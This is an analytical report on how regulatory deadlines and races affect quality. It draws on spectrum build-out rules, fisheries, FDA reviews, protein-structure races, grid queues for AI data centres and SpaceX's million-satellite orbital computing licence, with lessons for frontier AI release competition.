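When coverage is measured by population, a person counts as covered once a signal reaches them, however little spectrum carries it. Suppose two companies each hold a 20-megahertz licence for an area with one million people. One offers 5G on all 20 megahertz to 700,000 people, and the other runs a 0.2-megahertz sensor network that reaches the same 700,000. Both have covered 70 per cent of the population. If the regulator instead multiplied the spectrum used by the number of people covered, the first company would have 14 million of a possible 20 million megahertz-people, or 70 per cent, and the second would have 140,000, or 0.7 per cent.

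Changing the measure also changes the cheapest way to comply.

| What the regulator counts | Cheapest way to comply | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Serve cities with a sliver of the spectrum | Leaves rural areas and most of the spectrum unused |
| Land covered | Use a few powerful transmitters | Makes companies build where few people live |
| Signal quality and speed | Build a good network and leave it empty | Does not show that anyone wants the service |
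| Customers or traffic | Give service away or generate artificial traffic | Punishes new companies and areas with low demand |

The FCC's 2026 conditions for SpaceX set standards for service quality. SpaceX plans to connect ordinary phones directly to satellites, which cannot share a frequency with ground stations in the same place, so the FCC waived the old population rules. By November 2029 the signal must be 5 decibels stronger than noise and interference, or about three times as powerful, for 70 per cent of the time across 90 per cent of each area's land. By November 2036 it must be ten times as powerful as noise and interference for 90 per cent of the time. The conditions also set standards for upload speed and for how much data each satellite beam carries per megahertz. SpaceX must support its maps with measurements, and it will lose the licence for any area that fails the final tests.

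These conditions are much harder to meet with a thin network than DISH's original rule, but they apply only outdoors and set no minimum number of customers. Rural carriers objected that the FCC was abandoning its goal of getting a ground network built promptly. The final deadline falls 35 years after the FCC first approved satellite operators for the band.

The FCC plans to auction Upper C-band, 160 megahertz of mobile spectrum, by July 2027. It will still measure coverage by population, but licensees can no longer meet their targets with narrowband service. The *Report and Order, Order of Proposed Modification, and Order on Reconsideration* (2026) requires them to cover 45 per cent of the people in each area within two years and 80 per cent within six. One passage in the order gives one and five years, which appear to be left over from a draft. Licensees may build private networks and links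 for the internet of things, but these do not count towards the targets. A company that misses the first deadline has one year less to meet the second, and if it misses the second, it loses its licence for that area.

A measure of use would have revealed DISH's problem sooner. If the FCC had compared DISH's traffic per megahertz with that of other carriers in the same area, it would probably have found that the network was lightly used, with at most 7.5 million subscribers despite covering 268 million people. But the same test could have led the FCC to take licences away from a company that was trying to become a fourth competitor. A regulator could reduce this risk by measuring coverage in the early years and use only later, once a newcomer has had time to find customers.

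Some of the people GAO interviewed preferred remedies that avoid having to choose a threshold. Under "use it or share it", a licensee that misses its target must let others use its idle spectrum. This is a milder penalty than losing the licence, so the licensee has less reason to build a token network. An annual fee would make idle spectrum expensive to hold, and the licensee could decide whether to build, lease or sell.

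### The licensees' case

Licensees often have good reasons for building slowly. At 220 megahertz, companies could not buy enough equipment for voice service, and in 2004 the FCC gave all of them three more years. GAO found that a lack of equipment was also the main obstacle at 39 gigahertz. Rural networks are expensive and have few customers, so companies rarely recover the cost. A company that builds before new equipment is ready may have to replace its network soon afterwards, which was DISH's objection to building a 4G network just before 5G arrived.

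Regulators also cause delays. At the time of GAO's review, 19 reports from 220-megahertz licensees had been waiting at least four years for an answer, and licensees said such delays made it harder to sell or lease a licence. EchoStar received an extension, but a new chairman, Carr, reopened it eight months later. Notice & Comment argued that Carr seemed unsure whether the company had to meet its 2019 commitments or those from 2024.

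The Upper C-band rules address one of these complaints by starting the clock only when satellite operators are due to have left the spectrum. In the neighbouring Lower C-band, the clock started when the FCC issued the licence, and companies had eight years to reach 45 per cent of the population and twelve to reach 80. But carriers there began commercial service about 11 months after the FCC announced the auction winners. They had strong reasons to hurry without a deadline, because millions of their customers needed the capacity and their rivals were also building. A deadline matters more to companies with few customers, which are also the most likely to build networks that nobody uses.

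## Speed and quality in fields where both were measured

Satellite and spectrum regulators seldom record how well equipment works or how thoroughly its owner tested it, so the better evidence on haste and quality comes from other fields. Researchers have studied fishing crews, drug reviewers, government buyers, gas firms and biologists, all of whom had reasons to hurry. In most cases, the researchers could compare people who faced a race or deadline with similar people who did not.

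### Fishing: a race for a shared pool

Some regulators limit a fleet's total catch and close the season once the boats reach the limit, so rivals can take any fish that one boat leaves. On the US West Coast, the main season for sablefish, a valuable deep-water fish, had shrunk to about eight days by the late 1990s. A captain who waited out a storm could lose much of the year's income. In 2001 the regulator gave each permit holder a right to a set amount of fish and about seven months to catch it.

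Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016), in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*, estimated that the rate of fishing on high-wind days fell by 79 per cent after the change. Wind is a good proxy for danger, because severe weather contributed to about four in five fatal fishing-vessel accidents on the West Coast between 2000 and 2009. The US fisheries agency's summary, *Dangerous Fishing May Be Endangered* (NOAA Fisheries, 2016), adds that the rate of safety incidents reported by the Coast Guard fell by 87 per cent.

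The incident figure is weaker evidence than the wind figure. Pfeiffer (2016) points out in a memo from the same month, *Safety Incidents in the West Coast Catch Shares Fisheries*, that the Coast Guard's records leave out near misses and anything crews concealed to avoid a fine. A fleet may also have only a few incidents in thousands of days at sea, too few to establish what caused a change. The wind figure draws on far more observations, because every boat decides whether to set out on every day of the season.

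A follow-up covered eight American fisheries that moved to individual quotas. Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan, in *A Safer Catch?* (2022), used records of individual trips and, for most of the fisheries, compared the change with a similar fishery that kept its old rules. They also estimated the extra revenue that a boat needed to expect before it would set out in high wind:

extra revenue = −d / g

where d is the effect of high wind on the log-odds of setting out and g is the effect of each additional $1,000 of expected revenue. For boats fishing Pacific whiting, d was −0.846 and g was 0.216 before quotas, which gives about $3,900. Afterwards the two figures were −1.043 and 0.073, which gives about $14,300. Crews with a guaranteed share could afford to be choosier about the weather.

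Atlantic scallop boats needed about $2,300 when anyone could fish. For the next two years, managers set a catch limit for each quarter and closed the fishery when boats reached it. The figure fell to $1,500 in that period, as one would expect if the limits had started a race. Under the quotas that followed, it rose to $6,000.

Crews did not always use their new freedom to stay in port, however.

| Fishery | Season before quotas | Season after | Share of trips begun in high wind |
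|---|---|---|---|
| Sablefish | 8 days | 214 days | Fell about 40 per cent |
| Snow and tanner crab, Alaska | 16 days | 229 days | Fell by roughly half |
| Red snapper, grouper and tilefish, Gulf of Mexico | 99 days for snapper, all year for the others | All year | Fell by about a third |
| Atlantic scallops | All year | All year | Fell 24 per cent |
| Pacific whiting | 161 days | 199 days | No clear change |
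| Red king crab, Alaska | 4 to 5 days | 93 days | No clear change |
| West Coast groundfish trawl | All year | All year | Rose by more than 50 per cent |

The 40 per cent figure for sablefish is well below the original 79 per cent. The follow-up measured the share of trips rather than the rate of fishing, and it allowed for changes among other sablefish boats. The two crab results are less certain than the rest because the researchers found no suitable comparison fishery.

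The groundfish boats had not been racing before quotas. Their old rules set two-month catch limits, which spread fishing through the year and probably kept boats at sea for more days than they needed. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest that quotas let crews catch the same fish in fewer trips, and that many crews gave priority to crab, shrimp and salmon, for which they still had to compete. Whiting boats had a similar reason to hurry, because many leave for Alaska in summer to catch pollock. For king crab, *Impacts of Rationalization on Exposure to High Winds in Alaska's Crab Fisheries* reports an increase in high-wind fishing, because crews used their flexibility to fish later in the year, when winds are stronger.

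Quotas also reduced the number of boats from 152 to 91 for sablefish and from 243 to 70 for king crab. Niaz Dorry, an advocate for small-scale fishers quoted in Leschin-Hoar (2016), thinks crews could be made safer without pushing small operators out, for instance by finding them customers who will buy whatever the weather allows them to catch.

### Drug approval: a deadline on the regulator

Drug companies pay fees that help fund reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return promises to decide by set dates. The targets are ten months for 90 per cent of new drugs and six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, so patients could get new treatments more than a year sooner.

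Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that FDA review deadlines concentrated approvals in the weeks just before they fell due. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a black-box warning, the strongest warning on an American drug label. Both events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The plausible range for withdrawals ran from 1.3 times the odds to almost 28.

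FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the association was not statistically significant after correction. Carpenter's team published a corrected analysis and maintained that the pattern remained. A larger study by Carpenter and three other colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. It also found evidence in the records of the FDA's advisory committees that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion.

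Drugs approved just before the deadline may have been riskier whatever the date, if reviewers approved the straightforward drugs early and needed all the available time for the doubtful ones. But drugs that ran past the deadline were presumably difficult cases too, and they did better than those approved just before it. A deadline effect is therefore more likely than not, although its size is very uncertain. These comparisons don't show whether the deadlines harmed patients overall, because they leave out the benefit of earlier access.

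### Budgets and gas leases: a deadline on the holder

American government agencies lose most of the money they have not committed by the end of the financial year on 30 September. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week as in an average week during the rest of the year. They measured quality using officials' ratings of 686 large information technology projects, worth about $130 billion. Projects that began in the last week had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating, depending on the controls used.

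Projects funded just before a budget expires may turn out worse mainly because they were less valuable to begin with, rather than because they were rushed. In Liebman and Mahoney's model, an agency holds money back for urgent needs, then spends what is left on projects it values less. Such a project can disappoint even if staff do it carefully. The expiry date causes the problem either way, but more time to write the contract would help a rushed project and not one that was barely worth starting.

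The Justice Department can keep unspent money for later technology projects, and its technology spending rose much less at the end of the year than that of other agencies. This supports the economists' account, but it is evidence from only one department. The project ratings also come from officials, who may judge some kinds of project more harshly than others.

The Haynesville gas leases give clearer evidence on timing because they expired on many different dates. Agencies all share one deadline, so anything else that happens every September could also affect their spending. Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis measured when firms drilled and whether the wells were profitable, but not how well the crews built them. A poor well in their study is mainly one that the firm would have drilled later, or not at all, if the lease had not been about to expire.

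### Protein structures: a prize for being first

Biologists work out a protein's shape by growing a crystal of it, firing X-rays at the crystal and fitting a model to the results. The first team to publish gets most of the credit, and teams usually cannot see how far along their rivals are. The shapes go into a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores them all by the same methods, so researchers can compare the quality of thousands of similar projects.

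In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 protein structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They measured quality by combining three scores that scientists cannot manipulate, for the sharpness of the data, the fit of the model and the number of implausible angles in it. They then predicted each structure's citations using only what a scientist could have known before starting, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein.

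Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 3.8 percentage points more likely than those at the 10th to be in a race that the archive's dates reveal, against a base of about 6 per cent. Teams finished work on them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the results was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The gap also appeared among projects led by the same scientist, so it does not just reflect careless scientists choosing popular topics.

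Controlling for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, which suggests that the gap isn't mainly due to important proteins being harder to solve. As a stronger test, Hill and Stein used structures from publicly funded consortia whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other teams, and so had less reason to care about being first. On the least promising proteins, the two groups did equally good work. Quality fell with importance in both, but more steeply among the other teams. This difference implies that competition lowered quality by about 0.4 standard deviations and shortened projects by more than four months.

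This estimate depends on difficulty rising equally with importance for both groups. It may be too low, since the consortia probably felt some competition too. They finished more than a year sooner on average, partly because they rarely wrote papers, and their speed did not in itself make their structures worse.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told each, at random, that a rival was either very likely or very unlikely to be working on it. Those told a rival was likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and their planned quality control was slightly lower, by 3.4 per cent on an index. Responses from 8,237 scientists in several fields showed the same effect on time in every field and lower quality in most. Fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted took part, and people may not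 do what they say they would. But because the rival's likelihood was assigned at random, the difficulty of the protein cannot explain the results.

Losing such a race sets a team back but is far from ruinous. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) finds that a beaten team is 2.6 per cent less likely to publish at all. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that second-place projects are nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal and receive 21 per cent fewer citations.

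Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but this was expensive because a better structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that, at about $120,000 per structure, scientists have spent $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971 improving work that racing had made worse.

### How well the satellite comparison holds

Each of these mechanisms has a counterpart in orbit and in AI, though some are closer than others.

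| Reason to hurry | Where researchers measured it | Satellites and spectrum | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals take from a shared pool | Fishing seasons | Filing early in the ITU's queue | Securing scarce power or chips before rivals do |
| The regulator must decide by a date | Drug reviews | A time limit on FCC licence reviews | A time limit on government tests of a model |
| The holder must use a right by a date | Year-end budgets, gas leases | Milestones and build-out requirements | Power or chip time that lapses if unused |
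| The first to finish wins more | Protein structures | Reaching customers before rivals | Releasing a model before rivals |

Satellite deadlines most resemble gas leases, because a single satellite can meet the ITU's first deadline just as a single well can hold a lease. The resemblance weakens at the later milestones. An operator that must have half of its constellation in orbit cannot comply with a single launch, so it has to make a real investment.

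Supply also differs. Agencies can usually find a contractor in September, and gas firms could generally hire a rig. A deadline cannot speed up work much where nobody can pay to go faster, as Amazon found with rockets. The gas study also helps little in judging how much risk a hurried operator would impose on others, because the firm itself bears the cost of a bad well.

Fishing is an imperfect guide to the ITU's queue. Fishing crews put themselves in danger because they had to go to sea to claim their fish. An ITU claim needs only paperwork at first, so nobody has to build anything badly to make one. The comparison would be closer if priority went to whoever launched first.

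For satellites, the drug studies are mainly a warning about review deadlines. Communications Daily reported in 2025 that space companies had urged the FCC to adopt "shot clocks", or time limits on its decisions. If the six months the FCC expects to need to review a debris plan became a binding limit, the plans it approved in the final weeks would deserve particular attention.

### How well the AI comparison holds

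Competition to release a frontier model most resembles the protein race. Hill and Stein set out three conditions for their result to apply elsewhere: competitors must agree on which projects are valuable, losing must carry a heavy penalty, and quality must depend on steady work rather than lucky breakthroughs. AI developers seem to meet the first two, since they pursue many of the same abilities and customers. The third holds in part. More testing finds more faults, but even a longer test would miss many of the faults that appear only after millions of people have used a model.

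Developers can also correct a model after releasing it, often within days, whereas improving a protein structure takes a new experiment. For ordinary faults, haste may therefore do less harm in AI than in biology. But corrections do not help people the model has already harmed, and a developer cannot recall a model once others have copies of its weights, the numbers that make it work. Customers find it harder to punish careless work in AI, because anyone can look up a protein structure's quality scores but no comparable measure of a model's safety exists.

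While the sablefish season was short, crews went out in storms even though they were risking their own lives. In the terms of the rushing inequality, they bore most of the harm themselves, but what they stood to lose by waiting outweighed it. AI developers would also be hurt by a disaster, and many people hope this will make them careful. The fishing evidence shows that such exposure does not guarantee care, although developers may judge a remote risk differently from a storm they can see.

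Secure quotas may have encouraged the groundfish boats to hurry in fisheries where they still had to compete, and to schedule their groundfish fishing around those. An AI developer needs power, chips and perhaps a licence at the same time, so a rule that removes the race for one of them could leave the developer hurrying just as much for the others.

If a government had to test a model within a fixed number of days, its reviewers would be in a position similar to the FDA's, though they would probably have less evidence. Drug companies submit results from human trials, usually after years of work under established standards. Testers of a new model have a shorter record to examine and less agreement on what a pass should require. The FDA's experience suggests watching for approvals that bunch just before the deadline, and comparing the later safety records of those models with those of models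 whose review ran past it. With only a handful of frontier developers, however, it could take many years to collect enough cases for a reliable comparison.

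## Power and sites for AI data centres, on the ground and in orbit

An AI developer that has bought its chips still needs a site with power to run them. In many places, getting a grid connection takes longer than building the data centre. Until recently, a customer's place in the queue depended mostly on the date of its request, but grid operators and regulators are now replacing these queues with tests of readiness. To avoid the wait, some developers have installed their own gas turbines, and SpaceX has obtained a licence for up to a million computing satellites.

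### From request to connection date

A customer that needs a large amount of power, such as a data centre developer, first sends the local utility a request stating the site, the power needed and the date. Power is measured in megawatts, and a thousand megawatts, or one gigawatt, is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Engineers then study whether the existing lines and transformers could carry the extra power, even on a hot day with a major line out of service. If they could not, the utility works out what it must build and who will pay for it. The customer signs an agreement and gets a connection date, often with the power arriving in stages over several years. A new high-voltage line can take ten years to build, compared with perhaps two for a data centre.

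Demand is also rising quickly. The University of Virginia's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) cites a prediction that data centres will account for nearly half of the growth in electricity demand by 2030.

Handling requests in order of date causes trouble because each study assumes that everyone ahead in the queue will connect. Suppose a substation can supply another 500 megawatts. Company A asks for 400 in January, and company B asks for 300 in March. B's study finds only 100 left, so the utility tells B to wait for a new transmission line. If A withdraws two years later, the engineers have to redo B's study, and B may have helped pay for a transmission line that nobody needed. Until then, A's request holds the capacity, much as a paper satellite holds frequencies.

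Duplicate requests are also cheap compared with delay. Suppose a developer wants one data centre and loses $1 billion for each year of delay. If another request costs $100,000, it is worth making whenever it raises the chance of connecting a year sooner by more than one in ten thousand. The developer therefore applies to several utilities and builds where it can connect soonest. Land dealers apply too, hoping to sell a site with a connection date attached. A utility cannot easily tell whether a project is also in other utilities' queues.

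The resulting requests add up to far more power than the grid could supply. In Texas, requests from large loads to ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, grew from about 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to about 226 by November 2025. Data centres accounted for more than 70 per cent of these requests. The highest total demand ERCOT had ever met was 85.5 gigawatts. In Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem said in February 2026 that about 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, more than the national peak demand of about 45.

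Some of the growth in these totals is real, and the totals do not show how much is speculative. The best evidence comes from Ohio, where the utility AEP Ohio had about 30 gigawatts of data centre requests. In July 2025 the state's regulators approved new terms for data centres above 25 megawatts. For up to twelve years, these customers must now pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. The requests then fell to about 13 gigawatts. Some of the lost 17 gigawatts may have been serious projects that moved to states with easier terms, but developers with firm plans would have had much less reason to leave than those only reserving a place.

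### What counts as ready

The main change for power stations came in 2023, when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between American states, issued Order No. 2023. It replaced first come, first served with what FERC called "first ready, first served". At the time, more than 10,000 projects with a combined capacity of over 2,000 gigawatts were waiting to connect, and most such projects had historically dropped out. Under the order, generators apply during a 45-day window, and the grid operator studies them together with equal priority, as the FCC does with satellites in a processing round.

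To enter, a developer must control 90 per cent of the land it needs and pay deposits that grow as the study proceeds. The developer of a 500-megawatt power station pays $250,000 for the study and another $500,000 as proof of commitment. If engineers find that the station needs $40 million of grid upgrades, the commitment deposit rises to $2 million, then $4 million, and finally $8 million when the developer signs the connection agreement. A developer that withdraws late can forfeit this money if its exit raises costs or causes delays for others. FERC had proposed accepting a contract with a customer as proof of readiness, but the final order requires deposits and control of land instead.

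Order No. 2023 does not cover large loads, which have usually joined the grid under state rules. In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed FERC to consider national rules for loads above 20 megawatts that connect directly to the interstate transmission system, and asked it to finish by 30 April 2026. Wright's proposal would extend deposits, readiness requirements and withdrawal penalties to these customers and make them pay for the upgrades they need. It would also offer faster studies to customers that agree to cut their use when the grid is short of power. State regulators objected that connecting customers is their job. The dispute matters for the race because developers can look for the state with the easiest terms as long as terms differ.

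Texas acted first with Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025 and applies to loads of 75 megawatts or more. A customer must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, show that it owns or leases the site, and make a financial commitment. It must also disclose whether it has a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change or withdraw this one. This helps utilities identify duplicate requests within Texas, but the rule doesn't cover requests in other states, such as Oklahoma or Ohio. Large loads that connect after 2025 must also be able to cut their power use in an emergency.

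ERCOT used to study each load separately, and a change in one project could make a neighbour's study out of date. In early 2026 it began designing batch studies, in which engineers examine many loads together and work out how much power each can have in each coming year. The first round is called Batch Zero. The exact filing date matters less within a batch, but a project that misses the cut-off waits for the next batch. Developers still have a reason to rush their paperwork before a batch closes, as satellite companies do before a processing round.

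PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, is short of power stations as well as power lines. Its December 2025 auction, which pays power stations to be available in 2027–28, fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target. A month earlier, PJM's members voted on a dozen proposals for dealing with large loads, but none won enough support. In January 2026, PJM's board decided that new large loads should either bring their own new generation or accept cuts when supplies run short. New generation is more useful than a deposit because it leaves more electricity for everyone else, but few companies can finance a power station.

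PJM has also tried choosing power stations on merit. In 2025 it selected 51 projects, totalling about 11.8 gigawatts, to join a study ahead of others. It gave points for size, reliability at times of peak demand and an early completion date.

Great Britain has reordered its whole queue for grid connections, which had grown beyond 700 gigawatts. Under rules that Ofgem approved in April 2025, a power station or battery must show that it is ready, usually through land rights or progress towards planning permission. It must also fit the government's plan for the country's energy mix. In December 2025 the system operator gave priority to 283 gigawatts of generation and storage. Data centres and other large customers had to show that they were ready but did not have to fit the plan, because it set no limit for them. Ofgem later began considering stricter rules for demand, including higher financial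 commitments.

| Rule | What proves readiness | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|
| FERC's order for power stations | Land and rising deposits | Developers with capital and sites |
| Texas's law for large loads | Land, a study fee and a financial commitment | The same, especially if they can cut their use |
| PJM's plan for large loads | New generation, or accepting cuts | Companies that can finance power stations |
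| Great Britain's queue, for data centres | Land rights, then progress on planning | Developers that secured land early |
| AEP Ohio's terms | A promise to pay for reserved power | Customers with strong credit |

These tests mostly favour the richest builder over the earliest applicant. A deposit of $50,000 per megawatt would come to $50 million for a one-gigawatt data centre, which would stop many land dealers. But such a data centre can cost more than $30 billion including its chips, so the deposit would be less than 0.2 per cent of the project's cost, and a large AI company could still hold several places in the queue at once. Land and planning tests reward speed more, because developers must start buying sites and preparing applications before they know when the power will come.

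AEP Ohio's terms might add pressure later on. A developer that must pay for 85 per cent of its reserved power, even if it uses less, has a reason to fill the building with chips and keep them busy. It need not rush to release models, since it could use the chips for safety tests or rent them out.

None of these readiness tests covers how an AI developer tests its models. Grid engineers would be poor judges of that, and a utility that refused power on those grounds would probably face a lawsuit. But a developer that spends six more months on safety gains no advantage in the queue, and it may have to pay for power it is not yet using.

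### Skipping the line with gas turbines

A developer can avoid the queue by generating its own power. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, going off the grid lets a company add power as fast as it adds chips, though at a higher price. Many companies are willing to pay it, since delay can cost far more than electricity. Some run on-site gas turbines until the grid connection arrives, then keep them as a backup.

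In 2024 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, installed 100,000 AI chips in a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. The grid could not supply enough power that quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. It treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without an air-pollution permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented the civil rights organisation NAACP, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs and argued that they needed permits from the start. Turbines like these emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, and the nearest neighbourhoods are mostly Black and already have heavy industry.

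In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines with pollution controls. Tests commissioned by the city found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but the law centre objected that they left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The dispute spread when xAI put more turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency made clear that turbines of this kind need permits.

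Memphis is a clear case of rushing that harms others, though the size of the harm is uncertain. xAI gained months of computing by not waiting for a permit, while people who had no part in the decision breathed the exhaust. A slow grid queue may therefore push the most impatient developers towards dirtier power.

Companies that want to generate power on site also have to queue. Makers of large gas turbines have sold much of their production years ahead, and customers pay to reserve a place in the factory's schedule. Companies that cannot get the efficient models buy smaller turbines, engines or fuel cells. The race for grid capacity thus becomes a race for generating equipment, in which an early deposit is a big advantage.

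### SpaceX asks for a million satellites and no deadlines

On 30 January 2026, days before it agreed to buy xAI, SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to one million solar-powered satellites carrying AI chips, which would not need power from the grid. It later named the system Starmind. According to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026), the company argued that computing in orbit could relieve shortages of power, land and cooling on the ground.

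The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a notice issued five days later, lists the rules that SpaceX wanted the agency to waive, including those on the processing round, deployment milestones and the surety bond. SpaceX was therefore asking for the largest constellation in American history with no deadline for building it.

In *Waiver Requests*, a part of the application, SpaceX made the legal argument that Starmind would not warehouse spectrum, which milestones and bonds exist to prevent. Starmind would send nearly all its data by laser to other satellites, including Starlink, and would use radio only as a backup. It would not interfere with other systems on its radio frequencies or claim protection from them, so other companies could use those frequencies as freely as before.

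SpaceX also used the public interest in faster AI to argue for fewer conditions. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), it told the FCC that fixed milestones would "stifle iteration" when demand for AI was surging, and that refusing the waivers would give foreign competitors an advantage.

At the same time, SpaceX was opposing Amazon's request for more time. The two positions are less contradictory than they look, because Amazon's licence gave it priority over companies in later rounds and Starmind's would not. Without that priority, a satellite that arrives late does little harm to a rival's radio links.

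But this argument covers only radio, and satellites also take up room in orbit. Amazon Leo (2026), Amazon's satellite subsidiary, petitioned the FCC in March to deny the application. It said deployment would take "centuries" even with all the world's launch capacity, and called the filing "a speculative placeholder rather than a complete application" (quoted in Forrester, 2026, *Amazon Leo urges FCC to block Musk’s 1m satellite plan*).

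SpaceX replied that Amazon was contradicting itself by calling the plan both unrealistic and anticompetitive. That reply is weak, because a plan that nobody will carry out can still deter others if they expect a regulator to protect it. SpaceX's better answer was that it did not seek exclusive use of any orbit. It calculated that the whole fleet would occupy only 0.005 per cent of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up. That figure suggests there is enough room, but it is little guide to the risk of collision, since satellites travel at several kilometres a second and cross one another's paths.

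Five days after the petition, while the application was still pending, FCC chairman Carr said that Amazon should concentrate on its own milestone, which it was about to miss by roughly 1,000 satellites (Via Satellite, 2026). Amazon's lateness had no bearing on whether its objections were right, and the remark gave other companies a reason to hesitate before objecting.

### What the FCC approved

The FCC approved Starmind on 25 November 2026, almost ten months after the application. It requires SpaceX to have one satellite in orbit by 2033, 10 per cent of the fleet by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, with each deadline falling on 25 November (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). These are the Part 100 deadlines for systems outside a processing round, which do not have to post a bond.

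SpaceX thus did not avoid milestones entirely, but its earliest deadline with any real force is nine years away. According to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), it must also report twice a year how many satellites it has in orbit, how many have re-entered the atmosphere and how often operators had to act to avoid a close approach.

The licence covers six altitude bands, but the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for the two below 600 kilometres. The other four start at 686 kilometres or higher, and SpaceX can't deploy there until it files a final debris plan and has its licence modified. The FCC normally requires satellites in this region to re-enter within five years of finishing their missions. SpaceX wants the option of moving some of its higher satellites into a disposal orbit or an orbit around the Sun, and the FCC put off deciding whether to allow this.

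This could affect most of the fleet. In March, SpaceX gave the FCC a representative layout of 998,240 satellites, all at 686 kilometres or above. The final licence has two more altitude bands, so the company may now intend to put many satellites lower down. If it does not, the time limit is already running for a fleet that it cannot yet launch.

### The launch rate behind the 2035 deadline

To have 100,000 satellites working by 25 November 2035, SpaceX would need to add an average of about 11,100 a year, starting now. It has more than 11,000 in orbit, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), so it would have to launch the equivalent of its present fleet every year for nine years. That fleet took seven and a half years to build, although SpaceX also launched many satellites that have since come down.

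The rate would rise steeply if SpaceX waited. The table shows the average number of satellites a day if SpaceX did no more than the minimum by each date.

| Deadline (25 November) | Satellites working | Satellites a day since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | Almost none |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 137 |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 365 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 |

Retirements make the task harder. If each satellite lasted five years, as Starlink's roughly do, any that SpaceX launched before November 2030 would be gone by the 2035 deadline, so it would have to launch all 100,000 in the final five years, at about 55 a day. Keeping a million satellites in orbit would mean launching 200,000 replacements a year, or nearly 550 a day.

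Launching 100,000 satellites by the 2035 deadline on Falcon 9 rockets carrying 29 each would take about 3,450 launches, or 383 a year. Computing satellites will probably be heavier than Starlink's, so the real number would be higher. SpaceX is instead relying on Starship, a much larger rocket that it is developing to be fully reusable. If each Starship could carry 60 satellites, launching them all would take about 1,670 flights, or one every two days until the deadline.

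Amazon's estimate of "centuries" is right only if launch rates stay near today's. SpaceX has raised its rate many times, and it told the FCC that Starship could eventually carry millions of tons to orbit each year. It was more cautious with investors, as Shi and Christensen of the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, describe in *To ODC or not to ODC* (2026). SpaceX's stock market listing documents mention unproven technologies, doubts about commercial viability and the risk that Starship delays would hold up the satellites.

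If SpaceX falls short, the FCC's usual cap for systems outside a round would apply. For example, if SpaceX had 20,000 working satellites in November 2035, it would lose permission for the other 980,000, though it could apply for them again.

If SpaceX were close to the target in 2034 and 2035, the size of that loss would give it a strong reason to hurry. The milestones are set in numbers of satellites, and SpaceX told the FCC that it plans different hardware for different orbits, so a fleet of small satellites with few chips could meet the deadline. Token deployment on that scale would be costly, though, and a company with 90,000 satellites in orbit might well prefer to ask for a waiver.

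### Objections outside the FCC's remit

In *SWF Filing* (2026), the Secure World Foundation praised SpaceX's safety record but asked the FCC to deny or defer all the waivers until the company supplied more detail. It wanted the agency to approve the fleet in phases, allowing each expansion only after SpaceX had met set standards. It mainly argued that rules written for one satellite do not control the total risk from a million. Even if SpaceX disposed of 99 per cent of its satellites successfully, up to 10,000 disposals would fail.

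SpaceX answered that it had only one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation. This is a very good record, but most Starlink satellites fly low, where a dead one soon falls out of orbit. A dead satellite at the heights in SpaceX's March layout would stay up longer. The record is therefore better evidence that SpaceX can build reliable satellites than that it can fly a million of them higher up without lasting damage.

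The American Astronomical Society fears that large satellites in high orbits will stay bright for longer each night, and that heat from orbiting computers will disturb infrared telescopes. SpaceX said it would aim for the brightness limit that astronomers recommend and work with observatories to avoid their instruments. Scientists do not fully understand what large numbers of satellites burning up would do to the atmosphere. SpaceX promised to deploy in phases and study the effects as the fleet grew, but it opposed a formal environmental review, arguing that the American environmental law does not apply to activities in space and that the aviation regulator already reviews launches.

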